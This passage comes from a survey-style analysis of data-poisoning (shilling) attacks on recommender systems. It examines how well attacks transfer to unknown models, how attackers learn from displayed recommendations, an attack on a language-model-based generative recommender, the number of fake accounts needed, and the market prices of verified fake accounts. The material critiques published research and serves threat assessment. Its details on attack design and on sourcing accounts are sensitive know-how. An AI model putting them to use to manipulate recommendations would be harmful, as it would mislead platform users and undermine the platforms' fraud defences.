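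The other attacks were less reliable. The random attack sometimes worked, but its results varied a lot between victims. The ItemAE attacks generally lost much of their effect on ItemCF, although one version did very well against Mult-VAE, perhaps because both models are autoencoders. A second WRMF attack, based on the method in earlier papers, was much weaker in most cases. It used the same data, number of accounts and type of surrogate, but trained the surrogate differently and used the incomplete calculation described earlier. An attack may therefore fail to transfer because the attacker calculated badly, so its failure doesn't show that keeping the model secret protected the platform.

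Huang and colleagues' transfer test makes a much smaller change, altering only the number of neural-network layers. Their victim, NeuMF, is the version of NCF that Tang and colleagues used, and it combines these layers with ordinary matrix factorization. On MovieLens 100K with 5% fake users, the attack's HR@10 for randomly chosen targets was 0.0151 when the attacker knew the exact network and 0.0150 in the transfer test. For unpopular targets, it fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141.

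On the Last.fm music data, the attack lost its advantage with 1% fake users, which is seven accounts. It scored 0.0022 for random targets, compared with 0.0024 for the random attack. With 5%, it scored 0.0214 and the random attack 0.0189. As in the partial-data test, most of the effect came from the extra accounts.

In their main results, Huang and colleagues also ran one of Li and colleagues' attacks, which targets ordinary matrix factorization, against the neural victim. This is a tougher test than changing the number of layers, although they don't present it as one. With 5% fake users and random targets, the attack scored 0.0090 on MovieLens 100K and 0.0210 on Last.fm, while the random attack scored 0.0078 and 0.0216. Optimizing for the wrong model family therefore helped very little, which fits the small increase that Tang and colleagues saw on NCF. Readers who want to know whether an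 attack works without knowledge of the model should look for a test on a victim from another family, because changing only the number of layers is too easy a test.

### Designing an attack for an unknown model

Xie and colleagues try to make the attack less dependent on the surrogate. In the notation used earlier, their attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*+\delta}),$$

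where $\theta^*$ is again the result of training on real and fake data. The attacker first trains the surrogate, then shifts its parameters by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that hurts the attack most. The next step is to adjust the fake profiles so that they work on the shifted model, and then the cycle repeats. The extra step added about 4% to the running time of Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens 1M.

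The main tests used WRMF as the surrogate and 1% fake users. The victims were WRMF, another matrix-factorization method called BPR, and three models (LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL) that pass information along a network of users and items. There were five randomly chosen targets, and a hit meant that at least one appeared in a user's top 20. These are the results on MovieLens 1M, where 1% is 60 accounts:

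| Victim | HR@20, no attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | Same attack with the new step | Improvement from the new step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 | 5% |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 | 30% |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 | 31% |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 | 17% |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 | 15% |

Xie and colleagues write that their method increases the hit ratio by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. Those figures compare the attacked model with an unattacked one, so they include the effect of Tang and colleagues' attack. The last column of the table shows only the new step's contribution, which is larger on every other victim than on the surrogate, consistent with the method's aim of improving transfer.

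The gains are much smaller on the largest dataset, which contains 52,643 Amazon book users. With 526 fake accounts, adding the new step to Tang and colleagues' attack raised the hit ratio on WRMF from 0.16% to 0.19%, so about 17 more real users saw one of the five books. Across the five victim models, the increase ranged from about 13 to 38 users, far fewer than the number of fake accounts.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument for why the method should transfer. If the victim's parameters $\theta_v$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the loss is smooth with constant $M$, then

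$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_v)\le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|+\tfrac{1}{2}M\epsilon^2.$$

The new step reduces the first two terms on the right side of the inequality together. The inequality is correct, but its condition is hard to justify. In matrix factorization, rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so two models can make identical recommendations while their parameters are far apart. If the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the distance between their parameters isn't defined. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

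Another experiment by Xie and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much knowing the model helps the attacker. They repeated the MovieLens test with LightGCN as the surrogate. Without the new step, Tang and colleagues' attack then raised LightGCN's hit ratio by 0.0115, compared with 0.0074 when the surrogate was WRMF. For a WRMF victim, the increase was 0.0129 with the matching surrogate and 0.0089 with LightGCN. In both cases, guessing the wrong model reduced the effect by about a third. This figure is approximate because the results varied by roughly 0.001 to 0.004 between runs.

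Adding the new step more than made up for that loss. On LightGCN, the attack scored 0.0642 with the new step and the wrong surrogate, compared with 0.0532 for the plain attack with the right surrogate. Keeping the model secret would therefore have lowered these attackers' score by less than the new step raised it.

Some other entries in these tables look unreliable. With the new step, Tang and colleagues' attack scores exactly 0.0783 on WRMF and 0.0434 on BPR whichever surrogate the attacker uses, which suggests a copying error. SimGCL's score without an attack changes from 0.0152 to 0.0242 between the two tables, although the choice of surrogate can't affect an unattacked model. A more important limitation is that all five victims learn a vector for each user and item, as the surrogates do. An older method such as ItemCF, or a system that relies heavily on item descriptions, might respond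 differently.

### Learning from what the recommender displays

An attacker can also study the site's recommendations. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the lists of similar items that many sites show on each item's page, such as "Customers who viewed this item also viewed". The attacker moves from item to item and records these lists. On sites that only show personal recommendations, the attacker opens accounts, rates some items and records what appears. The attacker then trains a surrogate model that learns a vector for each item, placing items the site recommends together close to each other. This gives the attacker an estimate of which items the site's algorithm treats as similar, but doesn't reveal the algorithm itself.

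Zhang and colleagues collected recommendation lists from live sites and checked how many of each site's top ten recommendations the surrogate reproduced. It reproduced 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 80% for Amazon books, 74% for Amazon as a whole, and 75–79% for MovieLens. The lower result for Amazon as a whole is unsurprising, since the sample of 50,000 items was about 0.014% of the catalogue. They conclude that attackers would do better to concentrate on one category.

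These percentages probably overstate the surrogate's performance. The test items came from the same collected data that the surrogate was trained on, so a high score partly reflects lists in its training data. The percentages still show that a patient outsider could gather useful information in 2021. At the collectors' rate of four requests a minute, 50,000 pages would take less than nine days.

Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks offline for ethical reasons, since a successful attack on the live sites would have changed what real customers saw. They trained known algorithms on public datasets, sampled the recommendations and attacked the resulting recommenders. For comparison, they ran Li and colleagues' two attacks, which assume the attacker knows both the algorithm and the data. The table shows the average hit ratio across ten target items in Amazon's digital music category for three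 matrix-factorization victim models.

| Victim | Fake-user fraction | Random attack | Better of Li and colleagues' attacks | Reverse Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 1% | 0.9% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| SVD | 1% | 0.9% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| BPR | 1% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| ALS | 5% | 8.7% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| SVD | 5% | 8.6% | 49.6% | 43.3% |
| BPR | 5% | 8.7% | 47.3% | 44.6% |

With 1% fake users, the attacker who had only seen recommendations was about half as effective as the fully informed attacker. With 5%, the attacker was 75% to 94% as effective. Not knowing the model and the data therefore handicapped an attacker with few accounts much more than one with many. However, the comparison may overstate how close *Reverse Attack* comes to a fully informed attack, because Li and colleagues' attacks use the incomplete calculation that Tang and colleagues criticized, and a stronger informed attack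 would widen the gap.

The offline setting also gave the attacker unusually good coverage of the items. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100,000 sequences of recommendations from each dataset, and on MovieLens 100K these covered almost all 1,682 films. Their live Amazon sample was far less complete. The study showed on live sites that recommendations can reveal item similarities, and offline that such information can support an attack, but it did not test both on the same site.

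### Querying a generative recommender

*AlignPoison* assumes the attacker can observe the system more easily, by submitting any history to the recommender and seeing the resulting top-K list. The attack targets generative recommenders, which generate the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. The attacker can't see the model's weights or the system that assigns these identifiers. They pick a popular item as a trigger and try to make the target item appear for users whose most recent interaction was with that trigger.

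The attacker uses the queries to help choose which items come before the trigger in each fake history. The method favours short sequences of frequently displayed items after which the recommender already ranks the trigger highly. The paper measures the benefit by comparing this method with fake histories in which random items precede the same trigger and target. The figures are percentage-point increases in how often the target appears in the top ten after the trigger.

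| Dataset | Random items, 0.5% fake histories | *AlignPoison*, 0.5% | Random items, 1% | *AlignPoison*, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Limiting the number of queries would do little to stop this attack. On the video data with 0.5% fake histories, the attack produced an increase of 18.4 points with 20 queries, 22.5 with 100 queries and 23.2 with the full search.

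Access to the interface is a stronger assumption. An ordinary shopper can't usually submit an invented history to a site and see what it would recommend. The attacker might imitate a query by opening a new account and clicking on one or two items, but the recommendations could also depend on location, device or other data the platform has about a new visitor. The paper lists its reliance on sufficient access to the interface as a limitation.

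If a platform offers no such interface, the random-item columns are the better guide, and their results are still worrying. On office products with 1% fake histories, querying the model added only 0.4 points, so an attacker who could see which products were popular but knew nothing else about the model did almost as well. However, these increases apply only to histories that end with the trigger, and the experiments used offline datasets rather than a working service.

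### From a single model to a production system

In all of these experiments, the victim is a single model that produces the final list. Large platforms often divide this work into stages. A retrieval stage cuts millions of items to a few hundred or thousand candidates, a ranking model scores them, and then a set of rules removes duplicates, enforces variety or blocks unsuitable items. In 2016, Google engineers described how YouTube handled the first two stages, using one neural network to select candidates and another to rank them.

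X's 2026 code release contains a pipeline of this kind. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and uses a retrieval model to find posts from other accounts. It filters out posts the user shouldn't see, such as those from blocked accounts. A neural network then estimates the probability of each of the 15 actions discussed in the previous section, and a weighted sum of those probabilities largely determines the order of the posts.

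For X, then, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the family and much of the architecture. That doesn't mean the attacker knows the other two items. When Twitter published its earlier code in 2023, it withheld the trained weights and the training data. Published settings can also go out of date, and a platform may run several versions at once to compare them. Most companies disclose less than X. According to Zhang and colleagues, public sources showed that Amazon, Airbnb, eBay and Spotify used collaborative filtering, but the companies hadn't revealed the specific algorithms. An attacker would learn only a very broad family from this.

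A pipeline could make an attack weaker because the target has to get through every stage. Suppose the fake profiles bring the target into the candidate set for 30% of users, the ranking model places it in the top ten for 20% of those, and the rules let it through 80% of the time. The final hit ratio is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 4.8%. A test of the ranking model alone, with the target already among every user's candidates, might give 20%. Ranking models can also use information that fake clicks don't change, such as an item's description or price.

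But a pipeline may also give the attacker more ways in, because platforms often combine several retrieval methods and the target needs to get through only one of them. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a method that works like ItemCF could be unusually easy to influence. An attacker who learns from displayed recommendations also doesn't need to know how many stages there are, because the lists reflect all of them. For example, Zhang and colleagues' samples from Amazon and Airbnb came from whatever systems those companies were running at the time.

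None of the five papers tests which of these effects is larger. A direct test would train the retrieval and ranking models on the same poisoned data, apply realistic rules, and record how many users' lists still contained the target item after each stage. Until a paper does this for the system in question, a hit ratio from a single model is weak evidence about a multi-stage platform, and it could overstate or understate the attack's effect.

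This objection is weaker for newer systems that drop the separate stages, because an experiment on a single model matches them more closely. *AlignPoison* describes a shift towards generative recommenders that do retrieval and ranking in one model, and gives the example of OneRec, which major short-video platforms use. OneRec's developers have published technical reports on its design, so an attacker could learn the model family and part of the architecture from them. The victim model in *AlignPoison* follows that design, with a much smaller catalogue and a language model of 1.5 billion parameters.

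## Converting a percentage of fake users into a number of accounts

Papers usually state the attacker's account budget as a percentage of fake users, such as 1%. The same percentage can mean a handful of accounts or a million, depending on how many real users there are.

| | Real users | 0.05% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | less than one | 9 | 47 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 60 | 302 |
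| Netflix Prize data | 480,189 | 240 | 4,802 | 24,009 |
| A platform with 100 million users | 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

One person could open nine accounts in an afternoon. Opening a million would take an organization, whatever the price of each account.

The fake accounts also have to rate items. If each one gives as many ratings as the average real user, adding 1% more users adds 1% more ratings, which is about 1,000 on MovieLens 100K and a million on the Netflix data. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the number of ratings in each profile as well as the number of profiles. It also points out that some shopping sites accept a rating only after a real purchase.

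Whether a published percentage is realistic depends on how the number of accounts an attack needs grows with the platform. If ten accounts have the same effect among 100 million users as among 1,000, applying the usual 1% to the larger platform gives one million accounts, which is 100,000 times too many. If the number needed grows in proportion to the user base, a successful attack with nine accounts on MovieLens is little evidence of what a small seller could do on a large site.

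### Where the usual budgets came from

Researchers were already using percentages in the mid-2000s. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) and *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues) both plot attacks on MovieLens 100K in which the number of fake profiles equals up to 15% of the number of users. Williams and colleagues explain that the database has about 1,000 users, so a 1% attack is ten profiles. Mobasher and colleagues consider the attacker's effort and note that sites may limit how fast anyone can build profiles, but they don't work out what their percentages would mean on a larger site.

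A percentage of all users can also be misleading if the attacker only wants to reach some of them. Williams and colleagues promoted films to horror fans, whom they defined as people who had given four or five stars to three particular horror films. Adding ten fake profiles, equal to 1% of the user base, raised the predicted rating for these fans by 0.6 stars, even on the more resistant of the two standard recommenders they tested. They used only combinations of films with at least 50 such fans, so the fake profiles could number as much as a fifth of the group they were imitating.

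Other papers fix the number of profiles instead, often at 50. Lin and colleagues chose 50 because it is "roughly the population which can manifest the differences among attack models". That is a sensible reason when comparing attacks, but it is not based on how many accounts an attacker could control. The number probably began as 5% of the users in MovieLens 100K, which would be 47. Lin and colleagues used 50 profiles on seven datasets with between 780 and 7,845 users, so the fake-user fraction ranges from 6.4% on the smallest dataset to 0.6% on the largest.

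They also varied the number of profiles on five of the datasets. The smaller and larger budgets were 25 and 75 profiles on FilmTrust, and 38 and 64 on the others.

| Dataset | Real users | 50 profiles as a fraction | HR@10, smaller budget | HR@10, 50 profiles | HR@10, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 780 | 6.4% | 0.104 | 0.455 | 0.616 |
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 5.3% | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.264 |
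| Amazon tools and home improvement | 1,208 | 4.1% | 0.562 | 0.549 | 0.523 |
| Amazon groceries | 2,212 | 2.3% | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Amazon automotive | 2,928 | 1.7% | 0.385 | 0.333 | 0.322 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that more profiles make the attack stronger. That is true of FilmTrust and MovieLens, but on all three Amazon datasets the smallest budget gave the highest hit ratio. Either the attack had already done most of what it could with 38 profiles, or the differences are noise. The fraction is also a poor guide across datasets, since the highest hit ratios came from the grocery data, where 50 profiles were only 2.3% of users. (The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is a loose one.)

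Percentages remain common in recent work. *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Li, Di and Chen, 2022) analyses attacks on MovieLens 100K with 1% and 5% fake users. Xie and colleagues found that a larger percentage strengthened their attack on both MovieLens 1M and the Gowalla check-ins. Experiments like these add fake users while the real users stay the same, so they can't show what happens when the platform grows and the number of fake users stays the same.

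### How the requirement grows in a simple recommender

A short calculation gives a partial answer for item-based collaborative filtering, the ItemCF of the previous section, which counts two items as similar if they share many users. Mobasher and colleagues explain that if fake profiles give high ratings to both a popular book and the attacker's book, the recommender counts the two books as more similar and is more likely to show the attacker's book to fans of the popular one.

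Suppose the recommender uses implicit feedback and measures similarity with the cosine formula, which divides the number of shared users by the square root of the product of the two items' totals. The popular item has $n_p$ real interactions, the target has $n_t$, and no real user has touched both. If $f$ fake users then interact with both items, the similarity becomes

$$\text{sim}=\frac{f}{\sqrt{(n_p+f)(n_t+f)}}.$$

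If a target item has 10 real interactions and the attacker has 50 accounts, the target's similarity to a popular item with 1,000 interactions is 50/√(1,050 × 60), or about 0.20. If the popular item has 100,000 interactions, the similarity is about 0.02, and the attacker would need around 4,200 accounts to reach 0.20.

The formula doesn't include the total number of users, so fifty accounts produce the same similarity on a site with 10,000 users as on one with 100 million, provided that the two items have the same numbers of interactions. But items on larger platforms tend to have more interactions. The next table shows how many accounts it would take to link a target with 10 ratings to an average item at a similarity of 0.20, treating each rating as one interaction.

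| Dataset | Real users | Average ratings per item | Accounts needed | As a fraction of real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 59 | 7 | 0.7% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 270 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Netflix Prize data | 480,189 | 5,655 | 246 | 0.05% |

Netflix has about 500 times as many users as MovieLens 100K, but the attacker needs only about 35 times as many accounts. On these three datasets, the required number of accounts grows much more slowly than the user base. Assuming 1% everywhere would overstate the number needed on Netflix by a factor of about 20.

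The attacker could use fewer fake accounts by linking the target to a less popular item, but fewer people would then see the target. An item with 1,000 fans can expose the target to at most those 1,000 people, however large the site is, though that may be plenty for a small seller. An attacker who wants to reach a fixed share of all users, which is what a hit ratio measures, has to link the target to items whose audiences grow with the platform, so the formula requires accounts in proportion to the user base. A fixed number of accounts is therefore a more natural budget than a percentage unless the attacker wants to reach a certain share of users.

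A similarity of 0.20 helps the attacker only if it puts the target among the items most similar to the popular one, and many other items in a large catalogue may have higher similarities. The result also depends on the similarity formula, since some versions for star ratings count only the users who rated both items. In this example no real user did, so a single fake profile that rated both highly could produce the maximum similarity of 1. A platform can prevent this by ignoring pairs of items with very few shared users.

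### Why learned models are different

The argument is weaker for models that learn a vector for each user and item. Li, Di and Chen give the training objective of one such model, WRMF. In the notation used earlier, WRMF minimizes

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} w_{ui}\left(r_{ui}-x_u^\top y_i\right)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|x_u\|^2+\sum_i\|y_i\|^2\Big),$$

where $r_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ interacted with item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ui}$ sets how much each case counts. The first sum covers every user and every item, including all the pairs with no interaction. Each real user who has never touched the target therefore adds a term that pulls its predicted score towards zero. The total number of users does matter here.

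An extreme case shows how much additional real users dilute an attack. Suppose all users have identical tastes, so that each $x_u$ is the number 1, all the weights are equal and there is no penalty. The best value for the target is then the share of users who interacted with it. With 10 real interactions and 50 fake ones, that share is 60/1,050, or 5.7%, on a site with 1,000 real users, and 0.06% on a site with 100,000. WRMF gives observed interactions extra weight, which raises both figures, but the dilution remains.

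At the other extreme, users fall into separate groups with nothing in common, and the model has one dimension for each group. A gardener's vector is zero in the horror dimension, so gardeners add nothing to the part of the sum that determines how a horror film ranks for horror fans. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends only on the size of the horror group, however many gardeners join the platform.

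Real models are somewhere in between. Because they have a limited number of dimensions, the groups they can distinguish probably contain more people on a larger platform. The required number of accounts would then grow too, but we can't tell how fast from this argument.

The number of fake accounts needed also depends on which users the attacker wants to reach. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that some "harder" users need more fake users before the target item appears in their recommendations. On MovieLens 100K, Li, Di and Chen divided real users into easy, medium and difficult groups according to how highly WRMF ranked the target item for them before any attack, then ran the attack by Tang and colleagues with 1% fake users. The attack put most of its optimization effort into the difficult and medium groups, whose hit ratios barely improved. A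 better-directed attack would start with the easy users. Reaching the first few users may therefore take very few accounts, and each additional user may take more.

### IndirectAD and budgets below 0.1%

*IndirectAD*, which appeared in November 2025 and was later revised, tests much smaller budgets than usual and reports noticeable effects with 0.05% of the user base. It aims to show that an attacker doesn't need 1%, which it describes as the typical minimum in earlier work, although both papers by Fang and colleagues had already tested 0.5% or less.

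The attack promotes the target through a second item, the trigger, which is easier to recommend to the users the attacker wants to reach. It has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate WRMF model on part of the platform's data, in these experiments half of it.
2. For each candidate trigger, the attacker runs one brief round of optimization to promote it and records how much the adversarial loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
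3. The attacker creates fake profiles with random interactions and adds both the trigger and the target to every one.
4. The attacker adjusts the other interactions to promote both items at once, with equal weight on each.

This resembles the similarity example, except that the attacker also tries to make the linking item more prominent. Testing all 20,679 items in the Amazon book data to find the trigger took about 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

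The percentages correspond to very few accounts.

| Dataset | Real users | Fake users at "0.1%" | Fake users at "0.05%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 | 5 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 9 | 4 |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 7 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 1 |

*IndirectAD* calculates these budgets from the half of the users that the attacker can see, but the victim recommender trains on all users. Ten fake users among 21,965 is 0.046%, about half the stated percentage. The paper's lower limit is 0.05% because 0.01% of MovieLens 1M would be less than one user. Like Lin and colleagues' 50 profiles, the budget is based on the needs of a benchmark experiment.

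The main result comes from the book data, with a target item of above-average popularity and a target group of users with similar tastes. Ten fake users raised HR@20 on WRMF from zero to 1.14%, and five raised it to 0.38%. Tang and colleagues' attack stayed at zero with ten fake users.

The paper doesn't give the size of this group, but it can be inferred from the reported percentages. On the book data, they are all multiples of 0.0952%, or 1 in 1,050. If the group had 1,050 users, 1.14% is 12 of them. The same reasoning gives a group of 847 on Steam. The table shows the inferred number of hits in brackets. Without an attack, all of these hit ratios were zero.

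| Dataset and budget | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 10 fake users | 1.14% (12) | 0.76% (8) | 0.76% (8) |
| Books, 5 fake users | 0.38% (4) | 0.10% (1) | 0.48% (5) |
| Steam, 7 fake users | 0.83% (7) | 0.24% (2) | 0.12% (1) |

So the attack produced roughly one hit per fake account, and sometimes fewer. These counts may be too high for a single item. In a separate test on a random third of the book users, the percentages move in steps of about 1 in 25,600. The dataset has fewer users than that, so those figures are probably averages over several target items or several runs. If the main results are averages too, the 12 hits may not be 12 people who saw the same book.

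The random third of users contains about 7,300 people. Ten fake users achieved a hit ratio of 0.40% in this group on WRMF, so an average target would have reached about 29 people. With five fake users, the same calculation gives about one person on WRMF but 24 on Mult-VAE. For books in the less popular half of the catalogue, ten fake users reached about 0.15% of the group on WRMF, or 11 people.

The trigger in *IndirectAD* does seem to help with ten fake accounts, but the later figures don't support the claim that ordinary attacks fail completely at this scale. Tang and colleagues' attack scored zero with ten fake users in the random-third test on WRMF. In a later test of whether the fake profiles are easy to detect, apparently with the same setup, it scored 0.31%, against 0.74% for *IndirectAD*. With five fake users, the scores were 0.15% and 0.19%, a gap no larger than the reported variation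 between runs.

In the detection test, repeating the same pair of items in every profile also made the fake profiles easier to detect. A simple detector scored each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together in the data. Its AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation) was 0.72 for *IndirectAD* and 0.60 for Tang and colleagues' attack. Putting the pair in only 30% of the profiles lowered the AUC to 0.61, but it also lowered the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

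On MovieLens 1M, the gains are too small to interpret with confidence. The paper lists hit ratios without an attack twice, once beside each budget, and the two sets differ even though neither involves fake users.

| Victim | HR@20, first clean run | HR@20, second clean run | HR@20, one fake user |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 5.36% | 5.82% | 6.20% |
| ItemAE | 5.78% | 5.57% | 5.99% |
| Mult-VAE | 6.41% | 7.04% | 7.25% |

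One fake user raised the hit ratio by 0.2 to 0.4 points over the second clean run, which the paper lists beside this budget. The two clean runs differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The attacked models scored higher than both clean runs for all three models, so there may be a real effect. But three fake users did no better than one, as the hit ratio averaged 6.48% across the three models with either budget.

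The number of people reached per fake account lets us compare these results with those from larger budgets. If a hit ratio covers all real users, this number is the increase in the hit ratio divided by the fake-user fraction. In Fang and colleagues' 2020 test on Amazon music, an increase of about 0.415 with 3% fake users means about 14 people per account. In Huang and colleagues' test on MovieLens 1M with all ratings visible, an increase of 0.0082 with 5% fake users means about one person for every six accounts. *IndirectAD* used an unusually small budget of ten accounts, but its reach per account wasn't unusually high. On the book data with WRMF, its accounts reached about one person each in the group with similar tastes and about three each in the random third, not counting anyone outside those groups.

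The distinction between the fraction and the number of fake accounts matters when someone applies the result to a large platform. If an attack's success depends on the fraction, 0.05% of 100 million users is 50,000 accounts. If it depends on the number, five or ten accounts are enough, but the attack may reach only a few dozen people. According to the paper, its results aren't direct evidence about industrial platforms, where an attacker would also have to get past bot detection and fraud checks.

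### A single fake user

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) presents an attack that uses one fake account, the smallest possible budget. The attacker knows every rating but not the victim model. The fake profile contains up to 50 items, mostly ones that the target item's real users also interacted with, plus some popular ones.

They tested it on three datasets with between 1,208 and 2,928 users, against seven victim models on each. The single profile did better than any other one-profile attack in 19 of the 21 cases. In 16 of them, its HR@50 was more than half that of the best competing attack with 50 profiles. These are some of the results on the Amazon tools data:

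| Victim | HR@50, one random profile | HR@50, Huang and Li's profile | HR@50, best competing attack with 50 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemCF | 0.010 | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| WRMF | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| LightGCN | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.151 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.203 | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| NCF | 0.301 | 0.481 | 0.883 |

If the increases are real, one account changed the recommendations of hundreds of people. But the paper gives no hit ratios without an attack, and some of the results are suspicious. On NCF, one random profile apparently got the target recommended to 30% of users. Fifty recommendations cover only 0.6% of this catalogue, so either the model was already recommending the targets widely or it is extremely unstable. The results on ItemCF and LightGCN are more convincing because the random profile had almost no effect there.

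A single account can also do more on these datasets than elsewhere. The average user in the automotive data has seven interactions, so a profile with 50 is about seven times the average length. In the tools data, the average item has about three interactions. If two such items share no real users, one fake user who interacts with both gives them a cosine similarity of 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. For two films with the Netflix average of 5,655 ratings and no viewers in common, one fake user would produce a similarity of about 0.0002, and reaching 0.25 would take nearly 1,900 accounts.

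That is 0.4% of Netflix's users, compared with 0.08% for the single account on the tools data. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, the required fraction fell as the datasets grew, because the target had only 10 ratings on every dataset. Here, both items become more popular as the platform grows. A percentage from a small dataset can therefore overstate or understate the number of accounts an attacker needs on a large platform. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know how many interactions the target and its linked items have, but few attack papers report this.

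## Estimating what the accounts cost and how many survive

An attacker who knows roughly how many fake profiles an attack needs still has to pay for them. Wang and colleagues list cost among the main limits on an attacker, alongside knowledge and the need to stay hidden. A short formula turns the number of profiles into a price:

$$C=\frac{N}{s}\left(\frac{a}{v}+m\right)$$

$N$ is the number of fake profiles the attack needs when the model trains, and $s$ is the survival rate, so the attacker has to create $N/s$ accounts. Opening an account usually requires a code sent by text message, and each attempt to receive one costs $a$. If a share $v$ of attempts works, opening an account costs $a/v$ on average. The last term, $m$, is the cost of the account's later activity, such as clicking, rating or buying.

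Suppose an attack needs 100 profiles and half of all accounts survive. The attacker has to create 200 accounts. If 80% of verifications work, that takes 250 attempts, which cost $25 at 10 cents each. Activity at 5 cents per account adds $10, for a total of $35.

The formula is only a rough guide. It includes the cost of failed attempts, although some vendors may refund them, and it assumes that every account finishes its activity before the platform removes it. Both assumptions push the estimate up. The formula also leaves out software, internet connections, the attacker's time and legal risk, and it prices the millionth account the same as the first, which pushes the estimate down. For a large attack, the omissions probably matter more.

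It also treats survival as an average. If 1,000 accounts each have an independent 50% chance of surviving, between 450 and 550 will almost certainly remain. But accounts from one attacker tend to share a phone supplier, internet addresses and click patterns, so one detection rule could catch all of them, and the attacker might end up with either 1,000 accounts or none.

### The price of a verified account

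Some companies use banks of SIM cards to sell text-message verification. The customer rents a phone number for a few minutes, and the company passes on the code sent to it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

The researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at any one time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that a script collects each vendor's prices and stock, and that offers with more phone numbers available count more toward the average. The index therefore measures asking prices, and a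 platform's average mostly reflects the countries where numbers are plentiful.

These are some of the worldwide averages for the year to July 2025:

| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The methodology page gives a typical price of around 50 cents, so accounts on the large social networks and Amazon are relatively cheap. Prices vary even more between countries. The average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. An attacker who needs accounts that appear to come from one of the expensive countries would pay far more than the platform average.

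When the researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, verification succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large provider and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attribute much of the gap to the type of number. Virtual numbers can often be identified as belonging to a business messaging service, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

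At Amazon's average price of 12 cents, the verification cost per account, $a/v$, is about 13 cents with a 90% success rate and 57 cents with 21%. These figures are approximate because they combine a worldwide price for one platform with a US success rate for another. Physical SIM cards also cost vendors more, so an attacker probably can't get both the lowest price and the highest success rate.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), an annual experiment for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, gives more recent prices for ready-made fake accounts, checked in three online markets between September and November 2025. Instagram and X accounts cost about one euro cent each. YouTube, TikTok and Facebook accounts cost 7 to 9 cents, and accounts on the Russian network VKontakte cost 72 cents. An Instagram or X account was therefore cheaper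 than the index's average price for verification alone. The report gives no reason for this, but sellers may be clearing out accounts already used for another customer, and such accounts might not last long.

Supply doesn't seem to limit attackers much. The University of Cambridge reports that vendors keep millions of verifications available for the US and the UK, and that Amazon is among the platforms with the largest stocks. Police action can interrupt this supply. iTnews' *Euro cops take down cybercrime network with 49 million fake accounts* describes a raid in Latvia in October 2025 that led to seven arrests. The Hacker News' *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network* (2025) reports that one service in that network had advertised more than 10 million phone numbers and codes for over 160 online services. The raid came after the index's study year ended, so the averages above don't include any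 effect it had on prices.

### The price of what the accounts do

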